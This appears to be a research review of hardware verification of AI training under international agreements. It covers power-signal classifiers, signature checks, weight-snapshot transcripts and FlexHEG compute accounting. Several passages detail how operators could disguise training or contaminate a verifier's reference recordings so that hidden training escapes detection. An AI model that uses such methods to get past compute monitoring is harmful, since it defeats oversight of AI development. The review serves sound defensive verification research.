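Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds, refitting the classifier after each round. A classifier fitted only on ordinary work detected between 0% and 100% of disguised runs, depending on the family. Once the fitting data included examples of a family, the classifier detected all further runs from that family.

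The tests on unseen families are closer to a verifier's situation, because a verifier will not have examples of every trick. The original paper reports 95.2% accuracy on disguises that its researchers made without knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% when they include two families made with that knowledge. Gargiulo and Kulp later gave the average for this test as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy for the whole collection of runs.

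Even these averages overstate how well detection would work against an operator with something to hide, because they weight each family equally and the operator would choose whichever disguise worked best. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%. The lowest was 43% against an adversary who knew the classifier and 59% against one who did not. The four families that used several GPUs had detection rates of at least 99.6%.

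A verifier can watch a long run for weeks, so it can still catch the run even if its detection rate per window is low. If each window gave an independent 43% chance of detection, the chance of missing ten in a row would be 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. But windows from one run are not independent, because a disguise that works in one window will probably work in the next. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a whole data center and tested a detector that tracks the repeating rhythm of training. The best disguise they found hid 73% of five-minute windows. After a day of observation, the detector had caught 87% of the disguised runs, with about one false alarm per thousand honest days. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped however long the test continued. The power readings came from a model rather than real chips, so the figures mainly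 show that longer observation helps the verifier but does not guarantee detection.

### The optimizer update in the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used their external probe, the coil around the power cable, to record one NVIDIA H200 while it ran 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. For each model they made ten recordings each of inference, full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation and gradient accumulation. They added 250 recordings of 25 other activities, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle, for a total of 930 ordinary recordings of five seconds each.

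To compare training with inference, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each model's fine-tuning and inference with the same batch size and sequence length, so a classifier could not tell them apart by the size of the job. They calculated 30 features from each trace, most of them describing how the signal's power was spread across frequencies. One random forest separated AI work from other computing, and a second separated training from inference. The researchers kept all recordings of some models out of the fitting data, then tested the forests on those recordings and other held-out traces. The forests correctly classified 97% of the test traces as training, inference or other computing. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%.

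A rough calculation shows why the optimizer update stands out. For a model with 8 billion weights and a batch of eight 512-token sequences (the study's usual setting), the forward and backward passes together need about six operations per weight for each of the 4,096 tokens, or 2 × 10¹⁴ in total. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) lists a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second for an H200, so these passes take at least 0.2 seconds.

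Now suppose that the update uses Adam, a common optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, and that all the numbers have 16 bits. For each weight the chip reads the weight, its gradient and both averages, then writes back everything except the gradient. That makes seven numbers, or 14 bytes:

8 × 10⁹ weights × 14 bytes ≈ 112 GB

An H200 can move 4.8 TB a second to and from its main memory, so the update takes about 23 milliseconds. During this time the circuits that multiply matrices are almost idle, which would explain the fall in power draw. The signal also shifts towards low frequencies, and in the recordings the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

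Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, each time fitting the classifier on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training traces for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. The features summarised the whole five seconds, so a brief event could have little influence on them.

The researchers therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. It measures the depth of the deepest dip in the trace as

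*D* = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current)

where "current" means the strength of the fluctuating signal that the probe picks up. A flat trace gives a value near 0, and a dip to 40% of the usual level gives 0.6. An idle moment can also cause a deep dip, so the rule requires more than half of the signal's power in the dip to lie below 10 kHz. Idle periods fail this condition because high-frequency noise dominates them. If the forest has labelled a trace as inference but the dip passes both conditions, the rule changes the label to training.

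This rule raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%, which strongly supports looking for an event that training needs instead of relying on general resemblance. However, Gargiulo and Kulp set the depth threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on their own ordinary recordings. When they set it on one part of the recordings and tested it on the rest, it did cause some. They also devised the rule in response to the disguise, so the 98% does not measure how well the rule would work against an operator who knew about it.

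### Does training draw more power?

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect such classifiers to keep working. If training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, it should also take about three times as much energy. They suggest that energy-based features may become more important as operators learn to hide other signs.

The threefold ratio is correct for energy per token, but a power reading measures energy per second. Suppose the 8-billion-weight model runs on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the chip can process 25,000 tokens a second in prefill. Training takes six operations per weight for each token, so the chip processes about 8,300 tokens a second. The chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in both cases, so there is no reason to expect a threefold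 difference in power, only in the number of tokens processed.

To use the ratio, a governor would have to count tokens. It might read the number of rows in each matrix, but during training the same 4,096 tokens take part in three multiplications for every layer. Unless the governor matched those multiplications to the same tokens, it would count the tokens three times and calculate the same energy per token as in inference. But matching them would already identify the backward pass, so the governor would not need the energy argument.

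Measurements confirm that busy inference can draw a lot of power. In tests for *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialised in inference, H100s serving a 70-billion-parameter model drew 90% of their rated power during prefill but only 34% during decode. Decode draws more when the chip handles many requests at once. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements of an H100 that drew 300 W when serving a language model with one request in progress and 600 W, about 86% of its rated power, with 128 requests.

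The difference in power draw between prefill and decode also depends on the hardware. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI accelerators, found that decode on NVIDIA GPUs typically drew 50 to 60% as much power as prefill. The figure was 75% on SambaNova's accelerator, and there was no difference on Cerebras's. A threshold in watts that worked for one design could fail completely on another. Inference can also use all the power an NVIDIA chip is allowed to draw. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) ran pretraining and inference under the same power limits, and on an H200 both kept getting faster as the limit rose towards 700 W.

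Large services may make the overlap worse by splitting prefill and decode between separate groups of chips. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* describes chips in such a system that run only decode. A chip in the other group would run only prefill and, under heavy load, would probably draw close to its rated power, as a chip in training might.

Rahman and Tajdari point out that a study of Microsoft's data centers found that inference drew less power than training. This may well be true on average, but a governor has to judge a single chip, which may be running the kind of inference that draws the most power. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy per operation varies too widely for even a precise energy total to show how much computation took place.

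### Patterns over time

The classifiers' success must therefore come largely from something other than average power. Rahman and Tajdari found that another static measure, arithmetic intensity (the number of operations a program performs per byte moved to or from memory), has a similar problem. They measured 286 configurations of non-training AI work on an H100, and 101 (35.3%) fell in the same range as training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, but decode did not. They chose these configurations to explore borderline cases, so the 35.3% is not an estimate for real data centers, but the overlap does show that two chips can have the same arithmetic intensity when only one is training.

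They concluded that a classifier has to look at how readings change over time. In the version they propose for actual use, the decision between training and inference does not use the absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed at all. It rests on the shape of the readings, their periodicity and their autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal resembles itself some seconds earlier. For power, the autocorrelation at a lag of *k* seconds is in essence

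*ρ*(*k*) = Σₜ (*P*ₜ − *P̄*)(*P*ₜ₊ₖ − *P̄*) / Σₜ (*P*ₜ − *P̄*)²

where *P*ₜ is the power at second *t* and *P̄* is its average over the window. A value near 1 means that high readings tend to follow high readings *k* seconds apart. Adding 200 W to every reading changes nothing, because the average rises by the same amount. Rahman and Tajdari calculated this for power, utilization and memory at lags from 1 to 20 seconds.

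Their 98.2% comes from a comparison that used all 166 features, including levels, so it does not show how well these patterns work on their own. Gargiulo and Kulp provide better evidence, because their probe does not register steady current and their features ignore the absolute size of the signal. Their 97% accuracy therefore does not depend on average power, and training was recognisable in their recordings for some reason other than the extra energy it uses per token.

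The two studies are very unlikely to be detecting the same pattern. Readings taken once a second cannot resolve an update that lasts about 20 milliseconds. They are also poorly suited to tracking a training step that lasts about a second, because samples can show a regular cycle's true period only if the cycle lasts at least two sampling intervals. In the data-center simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector found nearly all training runs with two samples a second, but only 33% with one. They also found that the rhythm is faint on a single chip, where it changed the power draw of a fully occupied A100, about 370 W, by only 0.4%. The large power swings in big training runs come from many chips pausing together to exchange data.

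Rahman and Tajdari's classifier must then rely at least partly on slower patterns, and some of these may be peculiar to small experiments. One of its features measures repetition from epoch to epoch, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Training on a small image dataset can complete an epoch every few seconds or minutes. A frontier pretraining run typically goes through most of its data only once or a few times, so it wouldn't show this repetition. The classifier also recognised language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters training on several GPUs, which suggests that it doesn't rely on epochs alone. The researchers attribute part of that success to NVLink traffic, but this traffic is not among their nine readings, so the classifier can only have detected its effects on readings such as power and utilization.

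Rhythm is an imperfect sign of training. Kimpson and colleagues note that a group of chips dedicated to prefill, or a large batch of inference jobs, may repeat the same work in a regular cycle. They also found a two-to-three-second cycle that came from an A100's own power management and appeared whenever the load varied. A detector of this kind therefore establishes only a repeating schedule. The optimizer update is a more specific sign because inference never performs one, but a governor would need to take readings far more often than once a second to catch it.

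### Workloads missing from the tests

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain only forward passes over 512-token inputs, which amounts to prefill, so no model in their study generated text. This may make the result look better than it is, because decode resembles the optimizer update in the two ways that make the update detectable. Both are limited by memory bandwidth, and both draw less power than the work around them. A server that alternates between reading prompts and generating answers will therefore also have periods of lower power. It is an open question whether the frequencies of these periods differ enough from those of an update, and the dip rule was set without any examples of them. Kimpson later recorded decode and prefill separately on an H200, but with only one model, which had 168 million parameters.

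Neither study covers serving at the scale of a popular chatbot, and Rahman and Tajdari name multi-user serving as a gap in their data. They did run inference on large models, but in a real service requests arrive at irregular times, differ greatly in length and join or leave a shared batch at every step. This irregularity could help a classifier by contrasting with the steady repetition of training, but it could also produce mixtures of prefill and decode unlike anything in the data used to fit the classifier. The 3.06% false-positive rate applies to the inference that the researchers chose to run, and it could be higher or lower for a commercial service.

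Their training runs were small too. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. The lack of true pretraining in the probe study is a minor problem, because full fine-tuning runs the same forward pass, backward pass and update. Scale could matter a great deal, because one chip in the probe study held the entire model and updated all the trained weights itself. Developers of large models usually split the weights and the optimizer's running averages across many chips. If 8,000 chips share a model with a trillion weights, each updates 125 million of them. By the same calculation as before, the update takes about 0.4 milliseconds instead of 23, which is much too short to show up clearly in a 20-millisecond average. The chips would also pause to exchange gradients, which might cause a larger dip instead, but nobody has tested the classifiers on such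 a run.

Every training trace in the probe study also contained at least one complete update, by design. When necessary, the researchers reduced the number of batches between updates so that a full cycle fitted into five seconds. A governor that can monitor a chip for hours needs this condition less, but the published detection rates were measured under it.

Neither study lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. When developers apply it to language models, the model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the computation is therefore ordinary text generation, with updates in between. A classifier that labels short windows would probably label the generation as inference, which would be an accurate description of what the chip was doing in those seconds. If the developer assigned generation and updates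 to different chips, the chips that generate might never perform a backward pass, even though the training run could not proceed without them. Ansari warns more generally that classification works only as long as training and inference have distinct signatures, and that they may become harder to separate as the two converge.

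## The case that a chip can only check what its operator declares

If the operator declares what a chip is running, the governor no longer has to identify the work from ambiguous signals. It only has to check whether the signals match the declaration, which may be a lie. This is a narrower task because the governor compares the signals with a few known patterns instead of everything a chip might do.

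The narrower question also makes cheating harder, because hidden training has to look like the particular work the operator declared, not just like something other than training. Kimpson adds that an agreement could require operators to declare every workload. Any undeclared workload would then count as an anomaly, even if nobody could tell what it was.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification in the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The verifier has to confirm, first, that declared uses of AI chips are accurate and follow the rules and, second, that there are no undeclared uses. They argue that most of the work is the same whatever the rules are, because the verifier has to establish which models, data and code the operator used before testing them against any rule.

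### A general classifier or a recorded signature

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways of using readings such as power draw and network traffic. In the default approach, a country runs many kinds of work on its own chips, fits a classifier to the labelled readings and applies it to readings from another country's chips. The random-forest classifiers described earlier are examples of this approach.

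Scher and Thiergart expect this approach to struggle for two reasons. The monitored country may use different models, different software or even chips of its own design, so the readings from its chips may not resemble the classifier's examples. The country can also run any code it likes, so it can change the readings deliberately. In their illustration, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. Slowing training to use only 20%, to match inference, would double the time or the number of chips it needs, which a determined state might accept.

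Their alternative is a signature check. The operator runs its usual permitted workloads while an inspector with temporary access to the code confirms what the chips are doing and records their readings as signatures. The inspector then gives up access to the code and monitors only the readings. If the readings depart from the signatures, or if the operator introduces a new type of workload, the inspector reviews the code again.

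This protects some secrets because the readings probably depend little on the content a model processes. An inspector could record the readings while a model answers harmless questions, and the operator could later use the same model on national-security material without showing anyone the data.

Scher and Thiergart thought the method could be ready in less than two years, but they based this on earlier studies in which nobody had tried to disguise the work. They did not know how finely an agreement would have to define a workload, since a model might have one signature on 128 H100s and another on 16. Inspectors could also struggle to be sure that the code they were reading was the code on the chips.

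Kimpson writes that Baker and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the verifier records the signatures of permitted work on its own hardware. The operator could not interfere with those recordings, but the signatures would have to remain valid for the operator's chips, which brings back part of the classifier's problem.

### A test on one GPU

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check using signals measured outside the chip, and ran one on a single NVIDIA H200. A coil around the GPU's power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU ran a small, 168-million-parameter language model, did other computing or sat idle. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling.

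Kimpson tried five ways of hiding training. In time-sharing, the GPU alternated between training and inference. In co-location, training ran as a second process beside the declared inference and used the capacity that inference left spare. Two methods changed the timing of the training steps, and the last lowered the GPU's power limit.

The detector was an isolation forest, which learns from only one kind of example. Kimpson fitted it to 680 five-second windows of declared work and none from training workloads. Each of the forest's 500 trees splits the examples at random values of randomly chosen features until they are separated. An unusual window takes fewer splits to isolate because it lies apart from the rest. The forest converts the average number of splits into a score *s*, which is higher for windows that look less like the examples.

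A separate set of 340 windows of decode and idling, from another day, fixed the threshold *τ*. The detector flags a window *x* if

*s*(*x*) > *τ*, where *τ* is the score that 95% of this second set fall below.

It flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other disguises. On declared work from a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

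Kimpson also ran the detector continuously, starting a new window every second and raising an alarm when three windows out of five were flagged. The test day contained 188 complete episodes of time-shared training that lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all of them, a median of 3.0 seconds after the first training step. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes started, but Kimpson counted these as detected because the detector flagged few windows between episodes.

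The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle. The remaining 28 minutes were decode and produced no alarms. A recording that short is compatible with a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. The test day included no prefill.

The margin was also thin, with a threshold of 0.629 and a lowest score of 0.658 for the hardest disguise. That score came from a co-located run in which neither process paused, so the GPU's driver alone decided how they shared the chip. None of the disguises was designed to defeat this detector, and none used diluted low-rank adaptation, which had caused the most trouble for earlier classifiers.

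A classifier fitted on the same GPU, with examples of training, did nearly as well as the signature check, so the check's main advantage is that it needs no examples of training or of the tricks an operator might use. Kimpson also fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and tested them on the new ones. The classifier fitted only to ordinary work missed the hardest disguise completely. The other, which was also fitted to disguised training, detected that run but labelled all the declared prefill as training. Differences in recording equipment may explain some of this, but Scher and Thiergart expected this kind of failure.

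An alarm from the signature check means only that the work was undeclared. Hidden training, open training and non-AI computing all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the score could not distinguish them. The detector also flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

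### Loud and silent failures

The signature check depends on reference recordings that the verifier makes on chips the operator controls. Kimpson describes two ways a faulty reference can undermine the check. In a loud failure, the check raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work.

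If the reference omits a declared workload, the monitor usually fails in an obvious way. When the reference contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU sat idle, which made it useless.

The monitor can fail silently because its detector is fitted to one set of recordings and its threshold is set on another. If a workload appears only in the second set, the detector gives it a high score, which raises the threshold. Hidden training that scores below the raised threshold then goes undetected. Kimpson produced this failure by fitting the detector to decode alone and setting the threshold on decode and idling. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work.

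The verifier can check for silent failures by running a known training workload and confirming that the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, compared with 100% for the working one.

A dishonest operator could make the monitor miss some disguised training by running training while the verifier records the reference. Kimpson simulated this by adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold, equivalent to 90 seconds of training in about half an hour. The monitor then caught none of the training that used the hardest disguise to detect, but it still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training.

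Testing with the known sample did not reveal the problem because the sample was training that had the GPU to itself, which looks very different from declared work. Training that shares the GPU with declared inference looks more like that inference and gets a lower score. If the threshold lies between the two scores, the monitor catches the sample and misses the hidden run. A useful sample has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training does, and a verifier may not know how close that is.

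Contamination has a similar effect when it is in the recordings from which the detector learns what is normal. When 7% of those recordings were of full fine-tuning, the monitor flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run but still flagged all of a low-rank adaptation run. A verifier who used low-rank adaptation as the known sample would have concluded that the monitor worked.

The verifier therefore has to ensure that no training runs during the recordings. It also needs recordings from more than one session. In a rough check, a reference taken from four minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode windows on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the same run. Kimpson likens the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors compare a warhead with a template and the hard part is showing that the template is authentic.

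### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

A power signature can show only that work resembles the declared work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking declarations against the model's weights, which are much more specific. The procedure has five steps:

1. At random times, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. In a large run, each chip holds only a shard, or part, of the weights.
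2. The firmware computes a hash of the shard, which would change if the weights did. It stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings and random seed, the training data in the order used, and copies of the full weights at intervals, called checkpoints.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator has to supply the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
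5. On a small cluster that both sides trust, the verifier repeats parts of the training to check the transcript, then checks whether the run it describes followed the rules.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few segments. Starting from checkpoint *Wᵢ*, it trains for *k* steps on the listed data and compares its result, *W′ᵢ₊ₖ*, with the operator's next checkpoint:

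‖*Wᵢ₊ₖ* − *W′ᵢ₊ₖ*‖ < *ε*

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The tolerance *ε* allows for small differences that arise even when the same hardware repeats the same calculation.

The chip's own evidence is the hash of part of its memory, taken at a time the operator could not predict, which makes it hard to substitute other weights later. Shavit calls a single shard "useless" to the verifier without a transcript, because the verifier does not know the other shards or how many there are. The operator would have to keep transcripts even for small runs, because a shard does not reveal whether it came from a small run or a large one. The verifier gets the model's size, training history and training data from the transcript.

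Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose a run uses a share *q* of the operator's chips, and each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that a randomly chosen chip has a relevant snapshot from the past 30 days is

*q* · (1 − *e*⁻³) ≈ 0.95*q*

If inspectors check *s* chips, the chance of finding no such snapshot is (1 − 0.95*q*)ˢ. In one of Shavit's examples, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations takes a year on about 4,000 of an operator's 100,000 H100s. This makes *q* about 4%, so about 60 inspections over the year give a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the run. Snapshots from before a run passes the legal limit cannot prove a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach about twice the limit.

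The design assumes that a false transcript is hard to construct. This is plausible because a shard contains millions or billions of values determined almost entirely by the data and settings, but nobody has proved it, and researchers found ways to fool an earlier method based on rerunning segments. An operator might falsely claim that a snapshot shows random starting weights, or report one long run as several short ones that each begin where the last ended. Shavit would counter both by requiring starting weights to come from a known random-number generator with a short seed. Operators could also commit to their data and settings before training, though this is harder in reinforcement learning, where the run generates much of its own data.

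The firmware also depends on a declaration to find the weights, because different programs store them in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests that the operator could identify the region that holds them and the firmware could log the compiled code, so that the verifier could check the claim later. Shavit sees no straightforward way for a chip to tell whether it is training a neural network or doing other work, such as running a climate model. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would not cover them.

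Baker and colleagues describe a related mechanism, the workload certificate. The chip would sign a statement that particular code and data had produced a model, or that a particular model had produced an output. The chip's system software would have to issue a certificate for every job so that the operator could not leave out an incriminating one. The same difficulty arises, because the software has to find the weights and data even if the operator has disguised them, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

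### Matching single kernels

A governor could also check a declaration one kernel at a time. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) did this to detect attacks on GPU programs. It recorded hardware counters while trusted kernels ran, compared the counters from later runs with these reference traces, and raised an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

Tiny marker kernels inserted before and after each kernel showed where it began and ended. The markers performed a rare memory operation that stood out in the counters, and they could also transmit details such as input size so the system could choose the right reference. In tests on an NVIDIA V100, the system detected an average of 96% of attacks that redirected a kernel to malicious code, with false alarms on 9% of normal runs. The false-alarm rate reached 25% for a sorting program whose kernels finished too quickly for the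 counters to take many readings. The system detected 95% of attacks that skipped part of a neural network, with 2% false alarms.

Almusaddar and colleagues also designed a validator that sits inside the chip, which is close to what an on-chip governor would need. It slowed programs by 4.6% on average and added only 0.03% to the chip's area, but they tested it only in a simulation of an old GPU, the GTX 480.

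Their system protects an honest user from an outside attacker and assumes that nobody can tamper with the counters. Under a treaty, the operator would be the suspect and would also run the program that inserts the markers. Matching kernels individually would also leave much of the semantic gap, because the same multiplication kernel can be used in both the forward and the backward pass.

### Stable services and changing research

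Declarations are best suited to a service that runs the same few models for months. Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to do this kind of work. If they are right, a modest set of signatures could cover much of a country's computing. Even here the evidence is limited, because Kimpson's reference covered only one small model on one GPU. An operator with many models and changing demand would need far more recordings, and nobody has tested how well the check works as the reference grows. Each new workload also widens the range of signals the detector accepts as normal, which could make hidden training harder to detect.

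Research is much harder to cover because developers may change a model's architecture, kernels or settings every day. If each change alters the signature, inspectors will need access to the code so often that the signature check offers little more privacy than permanent access would. The operator could avoid this by declaring something broad, such as "experiments", but the reference would then have to include training, as it would if a treaty allowed fine-tuning or small training runs. Kimpson's contaminated reference suggests that even a modest share of permitted training could stop the detector from noticing prohibited training of the same kind.

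Shavit's transcripts work better when things change because each run comes with its own description. They also add more overhead. A checkpoint can take up terabytes, and the operator has to store it until inspectors have finished with it. Chips working together on a run may all have to wait while one of them takes a snapshot. Shavit expects the total overhead to grow in proportion to the amount of computing and notes that operators would accept 1% much more readily than 20%.

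Both methods also require the operator to reveal secrets. Scher and Thiergart think that code and weights could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. They suggest that inspectors might live on site, with limited contact with home, until what they had learned was out of date, which could take from months to a couple of years. Shavit would have the operator hand over only hashes at first, then disclose the full transcript inside the trusted cluster, which would report only whether the transcript passed. But rival states would have to agree that the cluster's chips had no hidden weaknesses, which Scher and Thiergart think could take years of joint work.

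They also mention a stricter option in which an international authority would issue approved code for particular uses, such as running a named model on a named type of server, and chips would run nothing else. An operator with a stable service might accept this, but a research group that writes new kernels every day could not work this way.

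## The case for giving the chip signed facts from outside

A signature check compares an operator's declaration with what a chip is doing now, so it can't establish what happened earlier or on other machines. If an operator loads weights that other chips have trained for months and declares one more day of fine-tuning, the chip's signals will match the declaration. The governor would need a hard-to-forge record of the earlier computation.

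The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a design for producing such records. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes David Dalrymple's original concept, in which each device would enforce an agreed set of rules on its own and report nothing to anyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't observe malicious intent, and many safety properties of advanced models can't yet be defined precisely enough for a device to test them automatically. In the revised design, devices can exchange signed records with one another and with outside parties.

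### The guarantee processor

FlexHEG puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, where it can read all the instructions and data going in or out, and part of the AI chip's internal state. It signs statements with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the private key.

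Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call a component on the data path an interlock. They favour putting it there partly because a chip in a large job may, viewed alone, seem to be doing standard matrix multiplications. An interlock avoids some of the semantic gap by recording which data came into the device, which device sent it and where the results went. It can treat the accelerator as a black box, which should make it easier to adapt to new chips.

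Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would give it the best access, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work to displace older ones in frontier development. A faster option is to modify the network interface controller (NIC), which connects a server to the data center's network. But in NVIDIA's rack-sized systems, GPUs in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the NIC. A guarantee processor on the NIC would probably have to treat all those GPUs as one device, with one enclosure around them. Covering NVLink directly would take more computing power, because an H100 can move 900 GB a second over it, compared with 128 GB over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the NVLink traffic would take about 3% as much computing power as the chip itself has, and encrypting the PCIe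 traffic about 0.5%.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means keeping a signed running total of the computation that has gone into a model. The simplest version has three steps:

1. A device receives weights with a signed total of the operations already spent on them. Newly generated random weights have a total of zero.
2. Its guarantee processor checks the signature and counts the operations that its own chip performs.
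3. It adds the two numbers, signs the new total and sends it on with the updated weights.

A single total double-counts operations when a result returns to a chip that has already contributed to it. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds its 2,000 again, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000.

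Petrie and Aarne therefore attach a log with a separate entry for each contributing chip. When a device receives a log *L′*, it updates its own log *L* for every source *s*:

*L*(*s*) ← max(*L*(*s*), *L′*(*s*))

The total is the sum of the entries. Taking the higher value is safe because a chip's counter only rises, so the higher value already includes the lower one.

For example, three chips could train a model in two stages. One unit of work here is 10²⁰ operations, which takes an A100 just under four days at its peak speed. In the first stage, chip A starts from random weights, does 4 units of work and sends the resulting weights to B and C. In the second stage, B does 3 units on one part of the data and C does 2 on another. C then sends its result to B, which combines the two results.

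| Event | Log | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes the first stage | A: 4 | 4 |
| B finishes its part of the second stage | A: 4, B: 3 | 7 |
| C finishes its part | A: 4, C: 2 | 6 |
| B combines C's result with its own | A: 4, B: 3, C: 2 | 9 |

If B had added the totals, it would have got 13, because both include A's 4 units.

Before the first stage, the operator has to switch each chip off long enough to erase its memory. The guarantee processor then creates a new session number and sets its counter to zero. All the work a chip does after that counts, even work on an unrelated job, because the guarantee processor can't rule out that this work influenced the result. For most purposes, the log therefore gives an upper limit on the work behind a result. Petrie and Aarne mention one exception, work on results that a chip never sends. If 100 chips each write an answer, score it themselves and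 pass it on only if it is good, the log of the next chip will omit the work of every chip that sent nothing.

A log covering a million chips would be about 30 MB, which Petrie and Aarne consider small beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. It could still be a burden for smaller transfers. The output of the linear layer described earlier is 67 MB in 16-bit numbers, so attaching a full log would increase the data sent by almost half. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of entries.

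The guarantee processor also needs a count of the operations inside its own chip, which it can't get just by watching the boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, kernel code or an estimate from power use. The power estimate would be a weak basis for a treaty limit because energy per operation varies widely.

The operator can keep the log private. Devices could combine the entries and sign only the statement that a model took fewer than, say, 10²⁶ operations, which would disclose much less than one of Shavit's training transcripts. An operator could also use such records to show that it had not carried out a large run, by accounting for every job in a data center and showing that the operations, together with verified idle time, add up to the site's full capacity. Petrie and colleagues apply the term "compute accounting" only to this last use.

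### Classification and detailed verification

O'Gara and colleagues treat compute accounting as one of three tasks for verification hardware. It has the simplest requirements: a meter for clock cycles or some other measure of activity, a protected place to take the readings, and a key to sign them.

Workload classification means separating AI work from other computing, or pretraining from later stages of a model's lifecycle. A signature helps less with this task, because it can show that the readings came from a particular chip but not that the classification is correct. Classification needs indicators that stay reliable when an operator adds irrelevant computation to disguise the workload. Some indicators that O'Gara and colleagues suggest, such as the number of accelerators in use, aren't available on a single chip.

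Detailed workload verification checks the contents of a job, such as whether the training data included material on building weapons or whether the developer ran a required safety test. The verifier needs evidence from code and data that the operator wants to keep secret. The proposed solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep its contents private even from the machine's owner. The verifier's test would run inside it and release only the result. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that NVIDIA's version did not yet work across several servers. A year later, Ansari still named scale as its central limitation, but based this on the 2025 FlexHEG work.

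Compute accounting can still require some classification, because the log includes every operation whatever its purpose, even those used to serve a finished model. Chips that exchange data also merge their logs. Ten thousand connected chips serving a model, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would add 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days without changing any weights. The operator could avoid this buildup by restarting the chips from time to time and reloading the model with its original log. Otherwise the devices would have to show that the weights had not changed, which is part of the classification problem.

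### Facts needed for a verdict

A treaty may depend on several facts besides the amount of computation. In the table, "device" means an accelerator with its guarantee processor and enclosure.

| Fact | What the device can measure | What it can check if told | What it must accept on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's identity | A hash of the code that enters the chip | Whether the hash is on a signed list | That reviewers understood the code |
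| The weights' history | Operations since the chip last started | The signed log that came with the weights | Any history from before the log began |
| The other chips taking part | Traffic with its direct neighbours | The neighbours' signed identities and logs | That no hidden link connects them to more chips |
| Time | Clock cycles or elapsed time | A signed and dated message | That the sender's date is right |
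| Location | The delay in exchanging messages with a server | The server's signature | That the server is where its owner claims |
| The nature of the training data | The amount of data and its hash | Whether an auditor has signed the hash | The auditor's judgement of the contents |
| The purpose of the work | Nothing | Whether a licence covers the job | The purpose stated to the licensing body |
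| The rule | Nothing | The signatures and the version number | That the signatories had the authority to set it |

The program's identity is the signed fact that existing hardware comes closest to supplying. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use keys built into processors to sign a record of the software and data loaded for training. The record gives an auditor evidence of what ran, but it doesn't prevent a developer from running other software without one.

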